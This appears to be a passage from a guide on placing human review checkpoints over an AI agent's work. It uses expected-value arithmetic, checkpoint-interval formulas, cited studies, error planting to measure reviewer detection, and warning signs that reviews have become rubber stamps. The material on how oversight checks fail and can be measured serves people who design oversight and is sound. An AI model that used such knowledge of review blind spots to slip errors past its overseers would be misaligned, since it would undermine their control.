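Suppose a better model misreads the policy in only 0.5% of plans, and the manager, who now rarely sees a faulty plan, catches 10% of them. Reviewing a plan then loses $20 on average (0.005 × 0.10 × $20,000 − $30), and the best place for a check becomes the five largest refunds.

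Neither change alone would have been enough. With the lower error rate and the old detection rate, the review would still gain $20, and with the old error rate and the lower detection rate, it would gain $170. But both rates may well fall together, because people get less practice at spotting errors that rarely occur.

The loss can change too. If the shop trusts the better model with ten times as many orders, *L* could rise to $200,000, and the same inattentive review would gain $70.

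A break-even point shows how accurate the estimates need to be. The plan review is worthwhile as long as *p* is above *c*/(*d* × *L*), which is 0.3% at the original detection rate. A manager who can't tell whether 5% or 15% of her plans are faulty can still decide to review them, because both rates are far above 0.3%.

### False alarms and scarce minutes

Reviewers also stop some correct work. If they stop a share *f* of correct items, and each false alarm costs *F* in delay and rework, the value of a review falls by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*. With *f* at 20% and *F* at $200, the value of the plan review drops only from $970 to $934, but each sub-task review goes from a gain of $33 to a loss of $5.40.

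A reviewer who damages a correct plan, as some people did with the alarm errand, causes a much larger loss than a delay. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the plan review would stop paying for itself once the average false alarm cost about $5,400.

*Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, in one model of long computations, a program that looks for errors is never worth using if it ever raises a false alarm. Every alarm in that model forces the computer to redo work. A manager can check an alarm before acting on it, so she can tolerate some false alarms.

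Her time is also limited. Reviewing the plan is worth about $32 per minute, compared with $16.50 for the five largest refunds and $2.20 for the sub-tasks. If she has 45 minutes, she should review the plan and the large refunds. Reviewing the sub-tasks would take another 75 minutes.

A minute also costs more when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who delays the whole queue with each extra minute spent on one item. The best review time rises with the risk of an error and the cost of missing it, and falls as delay gets more expensive. When delay is expensive, low-risk items should get no review. At $4 a minute, each sub-task review would lose $12, while each large-refund review would still gain $40.50. A busy manager should therefore skip some checks entirely instead of rushing through all of them.

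### Two checks that catch the same errors

The table's totals would be too high if two checks caught the same errors. Suppose the manager's plan review catches 50% of misread policies, and the clerk's later review of the list catches 40%. If the two reviews are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and catch 70%. The clerk's review adds only 20 percentage points, so the calculation of its value should count only the errors it catches that the manager missed.

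The gain shrinks further if the manager and the clerk tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle. The manager catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, while the clerk catches 70% and 10%. Their overall rates are still 50% and 40%, but together they catch 94% of the obvious errors and 28% of the subtle ones, or 61% overall. At worst, the clerk catches only errors the manager has already caught, and the total stays at 50%. If they catch entirely different errors, the total reaches 90%.

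A second reviewer is therefore most useful with different evidence, such as the service desk's records. The same is true of a second review by the same person. Another half-hour on the plan would be worth $470 if the reviewer caught half of what they missed the first time, but someone who overlooked the wrong date once will probably overlook it again.

A later check can catch an error that an immediate second check would miss. Benoit and colleagues model computational errors that start too small to detect and grow with each round of calculation, so the same test can miss an error at first and find it later. The goodwill refunds similarly stood out only in the monthly totals.

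### Inspection stations in factories

Production engineers studied where to place checks decades before AI agents existed. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, from 1964, lets a factory choose both where to inspect and how much. It proves that the cheapest program lies at an extreme point of the possible choices, which greatly reduces the number of programs to compare. The value formula behaves similarly. If checking one ordinary refund loses 80 cents, checking half of them loses $80, and no other fraction makes a profit, so checking only some items pays only when the items differ.

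Placement is harder to calculate when inspectors miss defects. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* finds that the best policy at each stage is usually, but not always, to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another. According to *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, a known and steady error rate among inspectors can change the number and location of stations, while variation in an inspector's performance matters little. For the manager, this suggests measuring the clerk's average detection rate before worrying about how it varies from day to day.

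### How often to check long work

Some jobs have no natural stopping points. Suppose an agent spends several days correcting old order records, and each review takes six minutes. More frequent reviews take more of the reviewer's time but leave less work to redo after an error.

In 1974, John Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, solved the equivalent problem for computers. In computing, a "checkpoint" is a saved copy of the work, from which a job can restart after a failure. Let *C* be the time a check takes, *M* the mean time between errors, and *T* the working time between checks. The fraction of time wasted has two parts:

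- Checks use up about *C*/*T*.
- An error strikes halfway through an interval on average and destroys *T*/2 of work. Errors occur at a rate of 1/*M*, so they waste *T*/(2*M*).

The total, *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*), is lowest where its slope is zero, which means *C*/*T*² = 1/(2*M*). Solving for *T* gives Young's rule:

*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

At this interval, checks and lost work take up equal amounts of time, as Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in a similar derivation in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. With six-minute checks and an error every three hours on average, the interval is √(2 × 6 × 180), or about 46 minutes. Checks and lost work then use about 26% of the time. At 30 or 70 minutes the figure is only 28%, so rough estimates of *C* and *M* are good enough.

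Young's example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its work, so his rule gave an interval of 21 minutes between saves. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

Young's formula assumes that errors come at random and at a steady rate, that a check takes far less time than the average gap between errors, and that work restarts from the last good copy after an error. Young admitted that real failures tend to cluster, because people often think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Agents' errors cluster too, so the manager should check again soon after finding one.

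Young also assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens, which is true of a crash but not of a misread date. *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2015) extends the rule to errors that only a check reveals. These errors waste the whole interval instead of half of it on average, so the factor of 2 drops out of the formula and *T* = √(*C* × *M*). In the example, the interval falls from 46 minutes to about 33. If the reviewer can find the first wrong step and keep everything before it, the average loss is half an interval again and the best interval moves back towards 46 minutes, though the search also takes time.

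### Whether the checks should come early

Checks are spaced evenly on the assumption that each takes the same effort. But a reviewer who rereads the whole report at each check has more to read every time. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) prove that with a fixed number of such reviews, the gaps between them should never get shorter as the work goes on. If the effort of reading rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very beginning. If reviews take no effort, the best gaps are equal, give or take one stage. The result therefore matters little for a manager who reads only what is new since her last check.

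The experiments tested several schedules, each with three reviews, on ten-stage jobs. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and a judge that scored quality from 1 to 10. The table shows results for 40 literature reviews and 10 web pages.

| Reviews after stages | Literature reviews | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
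| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

For the literature reviews, every schedule did better than no review, and the differences between schedules were too small to mean much. The main drawback of late reviews was that the reviewer had about three and a half times as much to read as with the earliest schedule. For the web pages, the three schedules that spread the reviews out scored higher than the two that bunched them early or late. Nearly even spacing (after stages 2, 5 and 8) did almost as well as the best schedule. It also satisfies the theorem, since its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink, so the experiment provides little evidence about how uneven the spacing should be.

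*RippleCP* (2026) reports that in all three of its four-step tasks, coding agents' runs recovered faster from a copy saved after the second step than from one saved after the third. The average difference was less than nine seconds.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed method, in which each step can have its own error rate. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers assigned a time to each of these activities. Their program then works backwards from the end of the job, calculating at each step where the next check should go to minimize the expected remaining time.

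The method was tested with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Jobs took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the job 4.5% longer when it came late.

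Every job in that comparison contained an error, and at the assumed error rates, an agent would finish only about a third of its jobs correctly. For an agent that is nearly always right, the extra checks would mostly add time.

Sometimes it is better to skip the intermediate checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a three-step example in which a person has the advantage on the first two steps. Giving each step to whoever has the advantage costs 35.4 units, while letting AI do all three and checking only the last result costs 15.6. This works only if the last result reveals mistakes in the earlier steps, which a refund list without delivery dates would not.

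### When expected loss is the wrong standard

Suppose a job has a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake that would cost $50 million and close the shop. The expected loss is $50. A check that catches 70% of such mistakes saves $35 on average, so by the formula it isn't worth doing if it costs $40.

An average makes sense when the shop runs many similar jobs and can pay for the bad ones out of the savings on the rest, but not when one bad job could close the shop. The people harmed may also be different from those who saved the reviewer's time. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent's actions can affect people who neither authorized it nor operate it, and that these people need their own ways to object and obtain a remedy. No log is long enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand, and the higher probability would raise the expected loss to $5,000.

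In such cases, the manager should first set a limit on the risk and then find the arrangement that uses the fewest resources while staying within it. Aupy and colleagues do this for a supercomputer that keeps only its last three saved copies. If an error is discovered only after all three copies contain it, a ten-day job has to start again.

When saving took ten minutes, the most efficient interval was about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing the job was 1 in 2,617. When saving took only one minute, the most efficient interval fell below 35 minutes, so three copies covered much less time and the chance of losing the job rose to about one in two. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raised the wasted time from just under 10% to 15%. Faster saving had made the most efficient schedule far riskier, which became clear only when the risk had its own limit.

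Zhou and colleagues, whose model counts only time, also suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. At the shop, a payment above a fixed amount could always need a person's approval, even if the check isn't justified under the value formula.

### Plant errors and count the catches

*d* is usually the least certain number in the formula, because the manager can't count the errors that everyone missed. She can measure it by planting errors herself. Anthropic ran this kind of test when it swapped a dangerous command into testers' coding sessions. The planted errors should come from her own log, especially those that once got past a reviewer.

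| Layer | Planted error | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The plan counts from the checkout estimate | The reviewer rejects that date |
| Intermediate | A hand-off leaves out the service desk's list | The reviewer restores the list or stops the hand-off |
| Execution | A refund of £850 on an £85 order | The clerk refuses the payment |

Someone other than the reviewer should plant the errors and keep a sealed record of them. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. The payment tool must block a planted refund even if the clerk approves it. Someone must also remove the faulty text afterwards, or another agent may act on it. The test also needs unaltered items, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect detection rate.

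Planting 20 errors among 200 refunds would make one in ten wrong and put the clerk on alert. Spreading them over several weeks gives a more realistic result. A shop that makes only a few plans a month can instead show reviewers old plans, some of them altered, though people may read more carefully when they know no real money is involved.

If the clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. Even at 48%, each check of a large refund would gain $33, and at 85% it would gain about $61, so the manager can keep the check without another test. If the break-even point were inside the interval, she would need to plant more errors. Catching 56 of 80 would narrow the interval to about 59% to 79%.

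Passing each planted error through two checks also measures how much their catches overlap. Suppose the first check catches 10 of 20 errors and the second catches 8. If the checks were independent, both would catch about four of the same errors, for a combined total of about 14. If they catch six of the same errors, the total is 12, and the reviewers probably tend to miss some of the same kinds of errors.

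The overlap can also give a rough estimate of the number of real, unplanted errors. If two independent reviewers find 10 and 8 errors in the same work, with four in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, so about six remain undiscovered. With six in common, the estimate falls to about 13, of which the reviewers have found 12. If the reviewers share blind spots, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low, so the work looks cleaner than it is.

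### Signs that a checkpoint is failing

Planted errors give an occasional measurement, and ordinary records can provide warnings in between. An approval rate close to 100% is the best-known warning sign, but it means little without the error rate. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. If 10% of plans are faulty and the manager catches half of those, she should approve about 95% of all plans. If she approves 199 out of 200 while an audit shows that 10% are still faulty, she is catching at most 5% of the errors.

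Review time gives a clearer warning when it is too short for anyone to have read the plan. A 1,000-word plan takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so approval after 20 seconds means that nobody read it all. Software should record how long the plan was open, not how long the request waited. A long time on screen is weak evidence that the reviewer read the plan, because they may have been doing something else.

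Errors found only after a checkpoint are the most direct evidence of what it misses. If the plan review caught three misread policies last quarter, and the clerk and customers later found seven more, the review's detection rate was at most 30%, and lower if some errors were never found.

Smaller signs include comments only about wording, a single reviewer who raises nearly all the objections, and people who can't say afterwards what they approved. When several of these appear together, telling everyone to concentrate is unlikely to fix the problem. The manager can shorten the queue, show different evidence or change the reviewer. If a new test shows that the checkpoint still catches almost no errors, she should remove it, since the clerk may be checking less carefully, thinking that someone has already examined the plan.

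### Move the checkpoint when the agent changes

A better model changes *p*, usually by different amounts at different layers. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating error rates as results come in. In the simplest version, the manager starts with 20 audited jobs, of which two, or 10%, had a faulty plan. If one of the next 60 jobs has a faulty plan, the rate falls to 3 in 80, or 3.75%. With detection still at 50%, the plan review is worth $345, so the manager keeps it.

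She has to use audited jobs. If she counts every job without a complaint as a success, a reviewer who misses errors will make the agent look more reliable, and the formula will then recommend even less review. To show with reasonable confidence that plan errors have fallen below the 0.3% break-even point, she would need about 1,000 audited jobs with no plan errors. Few shops have that many, so plan review will often stay in place because there isn't enough evidence to justify removing it.

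Better models allow longer stretches of unsupervised work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, higher reliability can only increase the number of steps that AI carries out. But under Young's rule, the interval between checks grows more slowly than reliability. If errors become four times rarer, from one every three hours to one every twelve, the interval only doubles, to 93 minutes.

The old figures can also become outdated when the model stays the same. Zhu and Cai treat an agent's performance as a property of the whole arrangement, including the surrounding software, the environment and the person who gives the agent authority. For example, a new payment tool that accepts pence instead of pounds could suddenly change the error rate. Zhu and Cai would let an agent do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures, recover from them and stay in control. The manager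 should therefore replay old jobs with larger refunds, and plant errors of that size, before she raises the £50 limit.

When she moves a check, she should keep the old one running on a random tenth of jobs for a couple of months. If the old check catches errors that the new one misses, she can restore it before the losses grow.
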